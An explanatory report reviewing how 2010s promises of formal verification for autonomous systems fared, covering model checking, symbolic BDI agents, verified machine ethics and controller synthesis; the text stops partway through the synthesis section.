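# What became of the formal guarantees promised for autonomous systems in the 2010s

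## What was promised, and what a formal guarantee is

Formal methods are techniques for describing computer systems mathematically and proving statements about them. By the 2010s, engineers had applied them to chips, cryptographic protocols, compilers and operating systems. During that decade, some researchers proposed extending them to autonomous systems, meaning machines and programs that choose actions without a person deciding each one. They hoped to prove, before a drone or robot went into service, that it would never do certain harmful things.

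The proposal was a response to the difficulty of certifying autonomous aircraft. In 2010 pilots on the ground still flew the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones, as FlightGlobal reported, and the service wanted machines that needed fewer people. Its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, made autonomy the main theme of *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), a plan for two decades of research, but he saw certification as the obstacle. A highly autonomous aircraft can meet so many combinations of inputs that testers can try only "an insignificantly small fraction" of them. Engineers could already build such aircraft but had no accepted way to show that the aircraft could be trusted, so only low levels of autonomy could be certified. Dahm thought a solution might take a decade or more, and worried that adversaries would field uncertified machines in the meantime.

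Space and road vehicles both needed software that could be trusted without a person ready to intervene. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2014), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave the example of the Mars rover. Nobody can steer it directly from Earth, so its software must make irreversible decisions in changing surroundings and almost never fail. Armando Tacchella, a computer scientist at the University of Genoa, thought that a shipping company could in principle already send out parcels in Google's driverless cars with nobody on board, but that this would not happen any time soon (MIRI, *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, 2014). One reason he gave was that nobody could yet ensure safe behaviour without an operator ready to press an emergency stop.

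Proofs were attractive because a proof can cover every case at once, including those nobody thought of, while testing examines cases one at a time. But a proof applies to a mathematical description, which someone has to write.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A formal guarantee is a mathematically proved statement that a model of a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The specification is an exact statement, usually in logic, of what the system must do or must never do. The assumptions are the conditions accepted without proof.

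An electronic door lock is small enough to show every part. In the model the lock has two states, locked and unlocked. A correct code takes it from locked to unlocked, and ten seconds later a timer takes it back. Nothing else changes its state. The specification is that the lock never passes from locked to unlocked unless someone has just entered the correct code. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, this becomes

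□ ((locked ∧ ○ unlocked) → code)

where □ means "at every moment", ○ means "at the next moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "only if". The proof assumes that the bolt moves when the electronics tell it to and at no other time. The proof itself takes one line: the model contains two transitions, only one of them leads from locked to unlocked, and that one requires the code.

Suppose the real lock also has a fire-alarm input that releases the bolt, and the designer left it out of the model. The door can then open without a code. The proof is still valid, but only for the lock as modeled. Or suppose the model is complete but a burglar forces the bolt with a crowbar, in which case the assumption was false. The line between model and assumption is partly the designer's choice. The designer could have included the crowbar in the model, but would then have had to prove something about the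 strength of the steel. The specification may also be at fault. A stranger who has watched a tenant type the code can walk in without violating it, and a lock that never opens for anyone satisfies it.

Finally, a valid proof can be about the wrong object, such as last year's design when the chip runs this year's program. A supposed proof may also contain a mistake, though researchers learned to control this problem best. Johann Schumann, who worked on software verification at NASA's Ames Research Center, explained the usual way to catch such mistakes in MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014). A program that finds the prime factors of a large number is complicated and hard to trust, but anyone can check its answer by multiplying the factors. Similarly, a large, untrusted program can search for a proof while a small, trusted program checks each step.

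*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of a formal guarantee: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified machine can therefore still behave in ways its makers did not want, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ allows the unwanted behaviour. The paper's example of a bad ψ, taken from a standard textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again indefinitely. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

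Both problems have arisen in real projects. André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University proved that a ground robot would avoid collisions, assuming that obstacles stay still. When the group let the obstacles move, the proof failed until they also assumed a limit on the obstacles' speed. In MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, he warned that a mistaken assumption leaves "a true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality". Schumann worried about the specification. In his experience, a logical formula longer than five lines very probably contains a bug, and he expected the specification of any reasonably complex program to contain at least as many bugs as its code.

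Engineers describe this division as one between verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validation ("Did I build the right system?"). Proof is mainly used for verification. It can help with validation in a limited way, as when Platzer's colleagues tested whether a model had the ordinary properties anyone would expect of it. But Russell and colleagues pointed out that nobody can verify the specification itself in any straightforward way, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to compare the specification with.

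The gap is widest for the requirements that matter most to the public. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked Vassev, a researcher at the Irish software centre Lero, what engineers could formalise to gain confidence that a car would never injure a pedestrian. Vassev suggested listing critical situations and attaching a rule to each, such as slowing to 20 miles an hour near a school. An engineer can state and check such rules, but whether the list is long enough is a matter of validation and can't be established by a proof about the rules.

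### How a computer establishes the proof

Model checking is an automatic search through every reachable state of a model for a violation of the specification. The program starts from the initial state, follows every transition, and records each new state until none remain. For the door lock, the search ends after two states. If the program finds a violation, it can report the path that led there, so the engineer can see what to repair. If it finds none, the search amounts to a proof.

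Checking gets harder as locks are added, because the number of joint states grows exponentially. Ten independent locks have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint states, twenty have more than a million, and three hundred have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. This growth is known as state explosion, and Vassev called it the main issue facing model checking, especially where many processes run at once.

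The standard remedy is abstraction, which merges many detailed states into a few coarse ones. Careless abstraction can remove the behaviour that causes an accident. The safe kind is a sound over-approximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If the model cannot violate the specification, neither can the real system. The drawback, as Tacchella explained, is false alarms, where the checker finds a violation that only the coarse model can produce. The engineer must then refine the model and run the search again. This cycle may never end, although he reported that a reasonable number of refinements was often enough in practice.

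Theorem proving instead builds a step-by-step logical proof, with or without human guidance, that a computer checks. It does not have to list states. For the three hundred locks, the proof can show that an arbitrary lock opens only with a code, because its own rules require one and no other lock affects it. The same few lines cover three million locks. Proofs about harder systems need an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies the specification. Finding one often takes a skilled person a long time. This work cannot be fully automated, because for the richer logics no program can settle every question, and an automatic search may run forever on a statement that has no proof.

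Model checking is largely automatic but struggles with large systems, while theorem proving can handle unlimited state spaces but takes a lot of expert labour. Early in the decade, these methods could verify only fairly small systems. The best-known achievement was a 2009 proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, told MIRI that seL4 had about 10,000 lines of code, compared with a few million for Linux. Slides that Kathleen Fisher presented in 2011 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, similarly compared verified systems of about 9,000 lines with unverified ones of up to 40 million.

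### Certain and probable guarantees

The guarantees described so far are deductive, meaning that the specification holds in every possible run of the model. A probabilistic guarantee puts a proved bound on how often something goes wrong. Suppose the lock's motor fails to throw the bolt once in a thousand attempts, and the controller tries three times. If the failures are independent, the chance that the door stays unlocked is 0.001³, or one in a billion. That figure depends on the failures being independent. If rust causes them, a bolt that sticks once will probably stick three times, and the true figure may be close to one in a thousand.

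Autonomous machines tend to need probabilistic guarantees because their surroundings are uncertain. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, a computer scientist then at the University of Liverpool, gave the example of a robot that has at least an 80% probability of answering a question within 30 seconds. Tools such as the probabilistic model checker PRISM could already handle probabilities, but adding statements about what the robot believes and intends required combinations of logics that few people had studied. In general, Vassev said, deductive guarantees were available only for simple safety properties, while probabilistic ones covered more complicated properties but provided less confidence.

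Klein distinguished all this from another use of probability, which is to describe the doubt that remains about a finished proof. A perfectly verified machine can still overheat, or someone can drop it into a volcano. Verification makes it more likely that the design is right, but it doesn't rule out such events. MIRI applied the point to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to pursue goals across a very wide range of situations, and concluded that proofs about it would serve only as "especially strong probabilistic evidence".

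### What verification researchers expected in 2014

Many of these remarks come from interviews that Muehlhauser conducted for MIRI, several of them between January and May 2014. MIRI was concerned with machines far more capable than any that then existed, and it wanted to know what existing high-assurance engineering could contribute. Besides Vassev, Klein, Platzer, Tacchella, Michael Fisher and Schumann, Muehlhauser interviewed Kathleen Fisher, who ran a DARPA programme on secure vehicle software, and Josef Urban, who worked on combining learning with automated proof. The interviews are a useful record of expectations because they have dates and the questions were often about the future.

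Muehlhauser asked Vassev about at least two "cultures" he had noticed among AI scientists. People in one, including most of the machine-learning researchers he had spoken to, stressed that formal methods can handle only limited systems, and advised building something that works and making it safe near the end. People in the other, including most of the specialists in safety-critical systems, thought that strong guarantees generally require designing for safety "from the ground up". Vassev saw a place for both but leaned towards designing for safety from the start. Klein objected more bluntly to leaving safety until late. He repeated a colleague's phrase, "post-mortem verification", and asked what anyone could do about a serious flaw once the design was fixed.

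The interviewees were thus mostly people who had already chosen proof as their trade. Their answers are good evidence of what verification specialists hoped for, and poor evidence of what the rest of AI research expected. With that caution, the promises of the period come to seven:

- Michael Fisher and his colleagues would place a machine's important choices in a small rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and would verify its reasons as well as its actions.
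- Software would generate a robot's controller directly from written requirements, so that the controller met them by construction.
- Adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while running, would carry explicit knowledge of their goals and hazards in a logical form that engineers could verify.
- Engineers would use tools such as Platzer's KeYmaera to prove that vehicles avoid collisions, treating each vehicle as a hybrid system, one that combines discrete steps of computation with continuous motion.
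- DARPA's HACMS programme would generate software together with a machine-checkable proof of its safety and security, according to the summary that ACM SIGAda (2012) published.
- Proofs would extend to learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules.
- A run-time monitor, a small program that watches a system in operation, would hand control to a simple and trustworthy backup whenever a complex controller left its safe limits.

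None of the specialists promised complete safety. Vassev said that 100% was impossible, and he called his hopeful figure of "up to 99%" intuition. Schumann wanted proof used alongside testing and monitoring, not instead of them. Tacchella doubted that verification before deployment would be enough for a strongly autonomous robot, since most of the situations it would meet are hard to describe in advance. Klein noted that if a machine can behave in truly unexpected ways, by definition nobody can verify that it is safe.

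Tacchella's one bold forecast was more about society than mathematics. He was "quite skeptical" that strongly autonomous robots would appear unless their makers could show convincingly that they were harmless. If he was right, demand for proof would grow with autonomy, though it might not if companies could satisfy regulators and customers in some other way.

### The argument that only proof will do

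Steve Omohundro (2015), in *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, went much further, arguing that builders of future intelligent systems need mathematical proof of safety. Such systems could do great harm, he reasoned, so they must be safe and their builders must have very good grounds for believing it. An AI that had learned human morality by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) might in fact be safe, but he could not see how anyone would become sure enough to deploy it. The builders therefore need a convincing argument, and a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. He conceded that this was "not a trivial endeavor" but held that no other path appeared to be open.

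It is reasonable to demand grounds for confidence in a system rather than rely on luck. The step from "rigorous argument" to "proof" is harder to justify. An argument about a machine in the world needs premises about the world, and these rest on measurement and judgement, however rigorous the deduction. For example, a proof about a door lock can be flawless and a crowbar can still open the door. Proof can move all of the doubt into the premises, where people can see it, but cannot remove it.

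Omohundro's "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy" begins with highly constrained systems and properties comparatively easy to specify. The system must run only on specified hardware, use no more than its allotted resources, and not replicate autonomously or improve itself in uncontrolled ways. Several of these properties concern the computer itself. Russell and colleagues noted that the correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed, known machine, whereas a robot's designers know its environment only in part. Omohundro acknowledged that specification is harder for systems that interact directly with the world, and he left his approach to it for later.

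### Three grades of delivery

A published proof is a low bar for success, so this report sorts methods into three grades. A method is *in use* if a working product or service relies on it. It is *demonstrated* if researchers have shown it only in a study or a prototype, even one on real hardware. It is *not delivered* if someone promised it and nobody has shown it.

Each grade applies to a method for a stated purpose, so one method can have several grades. In 2014, Schumann could already name two cases in use. The developers of the automated train control on Line 14 of the Paris Metro had used a formal technique called the B method, and Airbus applied mathematical program analysis to safety-critical flight software. Neither case raises the grade of a method for proving that a car will not injure a pedestrian. A trial flight counts as a demonstration until an operator depends on the result,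 and a company's purchase of a verification tool counts for little unless the proof covers something in the product. The grade also does not measure how strong the guarantee is, since a method can be in use while proving rather little.

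## Checking the decisions of a symbolic agent

The first of the seven promises came from the University of Liverpool. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) pointed out that engineers usually ask what a program does and when. If the program makes its own decisions, they also need to know why it chose one action over another. A neural network can act autonomously, but its reasons are hard to read. The paper therefore proposed giving the important choices to a rational agent, which holds its beliefs and goals in readable form, and model checking that agent.

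The agent sits on top of ordinary control software. Fisher's lecture slides *Verifiable Autonomy* (2015) compared this arrangement to a crewed aircraft. An autopilot can hold a path, keep the aircraft level and plan a route around obstacles, while the pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. The agent would take the pilot's place. The control layer could contain almost anything, including neural networks, and engineers would analyse it by other means.

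This division makes model checking feasible. Control software deals with continuous quantities such as fuel pressure, which can take infinitely many values. The agent needs only a yes-or-no belief about whether a thruster is broken, and an abstraction layer between the two derives that belief from the pressure reading.

To check a symbolic agent, engineers first write it and list every input it can receive. They then check it against all combinations of those inputs, without assuming anything about how the world behaves. Finally, they add assumptions or separately proved theorems about the sensors, motors and surroundings, and deduce properties of the whole machine. They must repeat the check if the agent's code changes, but if they only learn more about the surroundings, they can keep the check and revise the deduction.

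### A cruise-control agent

The Liverpool group wrote its agents in Gwendolen, a language that follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are the agent's information, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. The programmer supplies plans, each with a triggering event, the beliefs the agent must have for the plan to apply, and the steps to take.

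Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, used the language for an adaptive cruise control, which tries to drive at the speed limit without getting too close to the car in front. Two of its rules, put into plain words, are:

- Believe *can_accelerate* if you believe *safe*, and do not believe that the driver is accelerating or braking.
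- If your goal is *at_speed_limit* and you believe *can_accelerate*, then accelerate and wait.

The property to prove is that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front:

□ (**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

Here **A** means "the agent performs the action" and **B** means "the agent believes". The full program for a single lane has only one belief rule and seven plans, so a reader can see why the property holds. Only two plans contain the action *accelerate*, and both require the belief *safe*. One is the plan above, and the other responds to the driver's pedal.

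Checking an agent by eye stops working when new information arrives while several plans are half finished. The lane-changing version of the agent has eighteen plans. For such programs the group built a checker called AJPF on top of an existing model checker for Java. AJPF runs the agent's actual code on a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try another branch. Whenever the agent's code reads its perceptions, AJPF explores every set it might receive. The single-lane agent has four possible inputs (*safe*, *at_speed_limit*, *driver_accelerates* and *driver_brakes*), each present or absent, which makes 16 combinations each time the inputs can change. The lane-changing agent has seven inputs, which makes 128.

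Running the real code removes one of the gaps illustrated by the door lock, the gap between the program and a model of it. The surroundings still need a model, and the group chose a very coarse one in which any combination of inputs may arrive, even a driver braking and accelerating at the same moment. The model is meant to be a sound over-approximation, which means that it includes everything that can happen on real roads, so that the result also holds there.

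The cruise control also shows how a check of the agent can be combined with a proof about physical motion. Loos and colleagues had already used the theorem prover KeYmaera to establish a formula for the safe distance and to prove that cars obeying it do not collide. Dennis and colleagues showed only that their agent, despite its extra goals and its rules from the British Highway Code, never broke the constraint on which that proof relied. The combined argument still assumes that something computes *safe* correctly.

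### Satellites, and what the checks cost

The group's most realistic example was a program for satellites that fly in formation. Engineers had written it for a satellite control project, without verification in mind, and had tested it in simulation and on laboratory hardware. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If one line ruptures, the agent can switch to the other.

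In the simplest case a satellite must take up the middle position in a line. The checker established:

PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds → ◇ **B** maintaining(middle)

The symbol ◇ means "eventually". *PlanningSucceeds* abbreviates the assumption that whenever the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one. *PlanExecutionSucceeds* abbreviates the assumption that whenever the agent carries out a route, it eventually believes it has arrived. Under both assumptions, the agent eventually believes that it is holding the middle position. The results for a single satellite, on a 2.8 GHz laptop, were:

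| Faults the checker could introduce | What it established, if planning and execution succeed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent eventually believes it is holding position | 33 | 10 s |
| Thruster x may break | The same, if the agent can also repair the thruster by switching fuel lines | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Any of the three thrusters may break | The agent eventually believes it is holding position, or believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

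The last result covers more faults but is weaker, since the agent may only end up believing that a thruster is broken. The group wanted to prove the stronger conclusion for all three thrusters, but the conditions made the problem too large to construct in a reasonable time. Checking a lead agent that moved four satellites from a square into a line took more than an hour, even with only 3,333 states and no thruster failures allowed. The time depended on how much reasoning each new state required as well as on the number of states.

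These are small numbers for model checking, and Dennis and colleagues described their own technology as "actually very slow". Because of this, they usually had to limit the inputs for a check to finish, for example by never reporting a broken thruster. They also assumed that perceptions change only when the agent acts, and that no other agent sends malicious messages. Leaving out inputs weakened the claim about unrestricted surroundings, because the check no longer over-approximated the real satellite. The group listed the permitted inputs beside each result, so a reader can see what they left out.

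The exercise did find mistakes that simulation and testing had missed. For example, the original program had no suitable plan for when the agent learned of a broken thruster after aborting its manoeuvre, or when a repaired thruster reported a second fault. The group added plans for both. Fisher, Dennis and Webster described another bug, in which a satellite that received a new destination while recovering from a fault could try to fly to two places at once. Finding such bugs is useful even to an engineer who doubts that the final proof shows much about how the system would behave in space.

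Similar work followed on other machines. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues wrote a Gwendolen agent for a driverless taxi and checked what it does when a crash is unavoidable. The taxi must choose a direction where the collision would cause low damage if there is one, and otherwise a direction with moderate damage if there is one. AJPF explored 25,465 states to a depth of 444. The scenario had one ride and three stationary obstacles on a small grid, and Fernandes and colleagues said they were not yet concerned with the real world. The specification also counted only damage to the car, so the proof would still hold if a pedestrian were classed as a low-damage obstacle. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, lists further cases, including pilotless aircraft and underwater vehicles.

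### What the agent tries to do

All these properties concern beliefs, intentions and actions inside the agent. The Liverpool group proved that the agent never chooses an option it believes will lead to something bad, whereas a conventional safety proof would try to show that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe their aim as verifying "what the agent tries to do".

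One of their two reasons for settling on this was practical. Nobody has an exact model of the real world, so nobody can be certain what an action will cause. For example, nobody can guarantee that an agent will keep a satellite on its path, because a leaking fuel line may push it off. The group could show that once the agent detects that the satellite has left its path, it forms an intention to return. Whether the agent detects this depends on the sensors, which need a separate analysis.

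The other reason was a comparison with human pilots. We usually consider pilots safe if they competently make the safest choice given the available information. Safety arguments for crewed aircraft tend to assume that the pilot means well. The group argued that an examiner can inspect a rational agent's intentions instead of assuming them. The examiner can also distinguish a robot that caused harm through ignorance from one that knew of the danger and proceeded anyway.

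To apply this to aircraft, the group translated three of the British Rules of the Air into logic. One rule requires an aircraft that meets another head-on to turn right. It became:

□ (**B** objectIsApproaching → **B** direction(right))

Both halves of the formula are about the agent's beliefs. An aircraft whose radar misses the other plane satisfies it, and so does one with a jammed rudder, as long as its agent believes it is turning right. An agent that never believed anything was dangerous would pass every test of this kind. The comparison with pilots is also incomplete, because regulators test pilots' eyesight as well as their judgement.

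The guarantee is therefore only about as reliable as the agent's beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster recognised this and asked separately whether the system chooses correctly given its beliefs and whether those beliefs are accurate. Their method addresses only the first question. The second may be manageable for a satellite, whose sensors measure pressure and position. It is harder for a car, where the belief *safe* may depend on a neural network that interprets camera images, because nobody has an exact definition of what such a network should recognise.

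Dennis and colleagues had a simulated search-and-rescue robot look for a survivor on a grid of nine squares. The checker proved that the robot either believes it has seen someone or eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the survivor, they had to assume that its sensors are correct, that its motors take it where it believes it is, and that the survivor stays still. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the two might keep missing each other. Platzer's group had to give up the same assumption for its ground robot. The advantage here is that the assumptions appear in the theorem, where a rescue team can read them and object.

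### Checking a ranking of ethical rules

When an agent's reasons are explicit, they can include ethical principles. In 2016 Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Webster published a system called ETHAN, which handles emergencies for which an aircraft has no prepared plan. A separate planner proposes options and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. The agent then uses a ranking of those principles to pick the least bad option.

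*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) recounts the main test, an emergency landing. The principles, from most to least serious, were to avoid harming people, animals, the aircraft and property. The available sites might include an empty field, an empty public road, a field under power lines and a field with people in it. The group model-checked the agent for every combination of available sites and confirmed, for instance, that it would land on the road only if there was no empty field.

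They also checked a robot that guards a person against walking into danger, using Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a trial code of ethics. The laws put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The checker supplied all possible rankings of two or three candidate actions under each law. It confirmed that if the robot chose an action that broke the third law, every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had earlier verified a robot that simulates the effects of its possible actions on nearby people before it moves (*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, 2015). To check it, they had to replace the original robot's sum of numerical scores with logical rules for comparing outcomes.

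These proofs establish that a machine applies its ranking faithfully. They do not establish that the ranking is a good one, or that the labels on the options are true. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reviewed their own systems and several others, and found that the case studies either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or had an "oracle" supply the facts. A real aircraft would have to work out for itself, within seconds, whether there were people in the field. (Some of the other systems were ethical governors, which block actions another program proposes.)

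Dennis and Fisher doubted that asking the people affected to approve the ranking was enough to settle it, because of a case in which a smart home would not evacuate people during a fire. The home's software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They then considered a fire at night, when people need the lights on to see their way out. The lights were a bad consequence that served as the means to a good one, so the software ruled out the evacuation.

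Each of these entries looks harmless, and a resident could have approved them all. The software also applied the principle correctly, so it would have passed a check of the implementation alone. A second kind of check exposes the error, in which engineers state what should happen in a particular situation (in a fire, always evacuate) and test whether it does. The designers could not at first agree on a repair, but later leaned towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights, so it would no longer be part of the means of escape. In other words, they would change the model until it gave the answer they already knew to be right. That works for house fires, where everyone agrees on the answer, but it is little help with genuine dilemmas.

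### Duties in deontic logic

Other researchers wanted a logic designed for obligations. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) argued that ordinary temporal logic is the wrong tool for statements such as "it is obligatory for the car not to rear-end another car". Anything necessarily true is true, but an obligatory act may not happen. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, distinguishes necessity from obligation. It also raises the question of what a car should do after it has broken a primary obligation. A specification that only forbids collisions doesn't cover what the car should do after one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) addressed how to formalise and verify such obligations for autonomous vehicles.

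This line of work has continued, and *Formal Raising* (2026) describes two recent examples. Priya and Rao combined deontic and temporal logic and used automated theorem proving to evaluate loan-prediction software and COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Ghosh and Smith classified a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and model-checked the result, allowing for changing surroundings and several agents. Deontic logic makes a duty easier to state accurately, but someone still has to supply the duty and the facts it applies to. More generally, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) described full formal verification as unrealistic for complete, complex systems and predicted particular trouble with machines that learn new ethical principles.

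### Fisher's forecasts

In his 2014 interview with MIRI, Fisher made three statements about the future that can now be checked. The first was that layered designs, with a separate module for high-level decisions, seemed to be spreading. He admitted his evidence was anecdotal and came from conversations with engineers, mostly in aerospace and car making, because companies seldom reveal how their systems work. He also counted any separate "executive" or "control module" as an example, even if nobody called it an agent.

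With so broad a definition, the forecast was probably right, but it's hard to test and doesn't show that anyone verified the module. The method's proponents provide better evidence on verification. A decade after the original proposal, Dennis and Fisher wrote in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023), a book-length account of the method, that formal verification techniques were "not at all common in the development of autonomous systems". They added that few existing systems were fully autonomous, partly because regulators often did not permit them and people did not trust them. They still expected verification to help with both problems, and suggested that the law might one day require it for some systems.

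The second forecast was about the number of rules. Muehlhauser had asked whether 100,000 logical rules would be easier to understand than a network of 100,000 nodes. Fisher thought the rules would stay fairly transparent but conceded that proofs about them do not scale as well. He hoped a good symbolic language would reduce the number to 1,000 rules, or even 100.

Agents for narrow tasks needed fewer than a few hundred rules. Eighteen plans were enough to change lanes, but other software had already decided whether a lane was clear. The plans therefore did not replace a network of 100,000 nodes, since recognising a clear lane is much of what such a network would be used for. None of the agents described here shows that a few hundred rules can replace a large network in perception or general reasoning.

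In his third and boldest forecast, Fisher thought a logical agent could remain the top-level decision-maker even in systems, several decades away, that approached human-like general reasoning. Muehlhauser had asked whether it would eventually have to give way to more flexible, probabilistic reasoning. Fisher expected the agent to become more complex and to handle probabilities and deadlines, while planning stayed in separate modules below it.

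The decades in Fisher's prediction have not yet passed, but so far development has gone in the opposite direction. The systems that have come closest to general reasoning are language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. In a typical language-model agent, the network decides what to do next and calls conventional programs as tools. This puts the opaque part above the readable part, nearly the reverse of Fisher's diagram.

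### Joining symbolic agents to language models

Some researchers have tried to add learned components to symbolic agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which adds language models to a conventional belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework, and NatBDI, which lets people write an agent's plans in ordinary English. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys this work more broadly.

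NatBDI is harder to verify than Gwendolen. In Gwendolen, a plan that requires the belief *safe* applies only if exactly that belief is present. In NatBDI, a neural network judges whether the agent's beliefs, written in English, imply the plan's conditions. A checker could treat the network's verdict as another unknown input and explore both answers. But then it would have to consider a car that accelerates because the network wrongly judged the road to be safe, and the property from the cruise-control example would fail. Proving that property would require a proof that the network judges correctly. Language models can also make things up, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* warns that this may introduce false statements into the agent's beliefs.

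A different approach is to model-check the language model's own choices. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a tool that does this for small tasks, such as driving a taxi on a grid with limited fuel. The tool describes each state to the language model in words, records the action the model picks, and works out which states can follow, so it builds only the states that this model can reach. A conventional checker then examines the result. This gives an exhaustive guarantee about a neural decision-maker, which the 2013 method could not do. The method works only if the task has few enough states to list and the model decides without memory of earlier steps. The guarantee also covers only what the model does, not why it does it, which the Liverpool group had wanted to know. The language models tested did worse at these tasks than older methods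 such as reinforcement learning.

Many of the other tools check what surrounds the network rather than the network itself. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites work on verifying the workflow graphs that connect an agent's steps and on checking a robot's task plan before the robot carries it out.

Meanwhile, researchers have given the original kind of agent a more modest role. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Conventional navigation software drives the robot, and a Gwendolen agent watches for obstacles. The agent enforces one requirement: it must stop the robot at once if an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues verified the agent with AJPF and its connection to the robot with a second tool, Dafny, then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory. They did not verify the processing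 of sensor data or the software that carries messages between components. An emergency stop is much easier to specify than the work of a pilot, which the agent was meant to take over in 2013, and it remains useful if the navigation software later includes neural networks.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends a BDI agent for the main decisions at dangerous sites, for much the same reasons as in 2013. AJPF can check the actual code that the robot will run, and checking it beforehand doesn't slow the robot down in operation. But the community around these tools is small. Benjumea and colleagues chose Gwendolen for its support for verification, and acknowledged relying on help from the group that developed it.

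Model checking the decisions of a rational agent is *demonstrated* on the scale used here. Researchers have done it for programs that controlled satellite hardware in a test facility, a wheeled robot in a laboratory, and many simulated machines. No product or service relied on the result in any of these cases. Companies disclose so little that there may be unpublished industrial uses, and one good example would raise the grade. Verified machine ethics is also *demonstrated*, in scenarios where the designers supplied the facts. A verified logical agent in charge of a system with human-like general reasoning is *not delivered*.

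## Generating a controller from written requirements

The Liverpool group checked agents that people had already written. The second promise of the 2010s was synthesis, in which an engineer states the requirements in temporal logic and an algorithm either produces a controller that meets them or reports that none exists. Hadas Kress-Gazit, in *Synthesis for robots*, a talk about her group's work at Cornell University, described the aim as bypassing the cycle of manual programming and testing. Without synthesis, a task as complex as the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, took a team of engineers who wrote the control program by hand and tried it in one environment after another.

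Advocates call such a controller "correct by construction". Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), in *Synthesis for Robots*, a survey of the field, defined this to mean that the controller meets its specification in every environment the model allows, at the model's level of detail. They noted that this "does not mean that a robot will never fail".

### A game between the robot and its environment

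A robot might patrol two rooms, A and B, off the same hall. Room A has no door, but room B has one that people open and close, and the robot can pass through only while it is open. The robot must search both rooms repeatedly for as long as it runs.

The algorithm treats this as a game. In each round, the environment first sets the door open or closed. The robot sees the door and then moves to a neighbouring place or stays put. If the robot has a strategy that meets its requirement whatever the environment does, that strategy becomes the controller.

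As stated, the robot loses. The environment can shut the door and never open it again, so the algorithm reports that no controller exists. The designer therefore adds an assumption that a closed door always opens again. Writing □◇ for "again and again", the specification becomes:

□◇ open → (□◇ inA ∧ □◇ inB)

The left side is an assumption about the environment, and the right side is a guarantee about the robot. Now the robot can win. It searches A, returns to the hall and waits at B's door. When the door opens, it goes in, searches, leaves as soon as the door allows, and returns to A. The robot has to wait because if it only checked the door between visits to A, it might never get in. The assumption permits a door that opens for one round at a time, always while the robot is in A.

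To find the strategy, the algorithm works backwards from each goal. For room B, it marks every state with the robot in B, then every state from which the robot can be sure of entering the marked set in one round, and so on until nothing changes. When the robot is in the hall with the door closed, it can't be sure of getting closer to B, because the door may stay closed. The algorithm accepts such a state if, when the robot waits there, either it eventually gets closer to B or the assumption fails for good. It also checks that the robot can always move on from each goal to the next.

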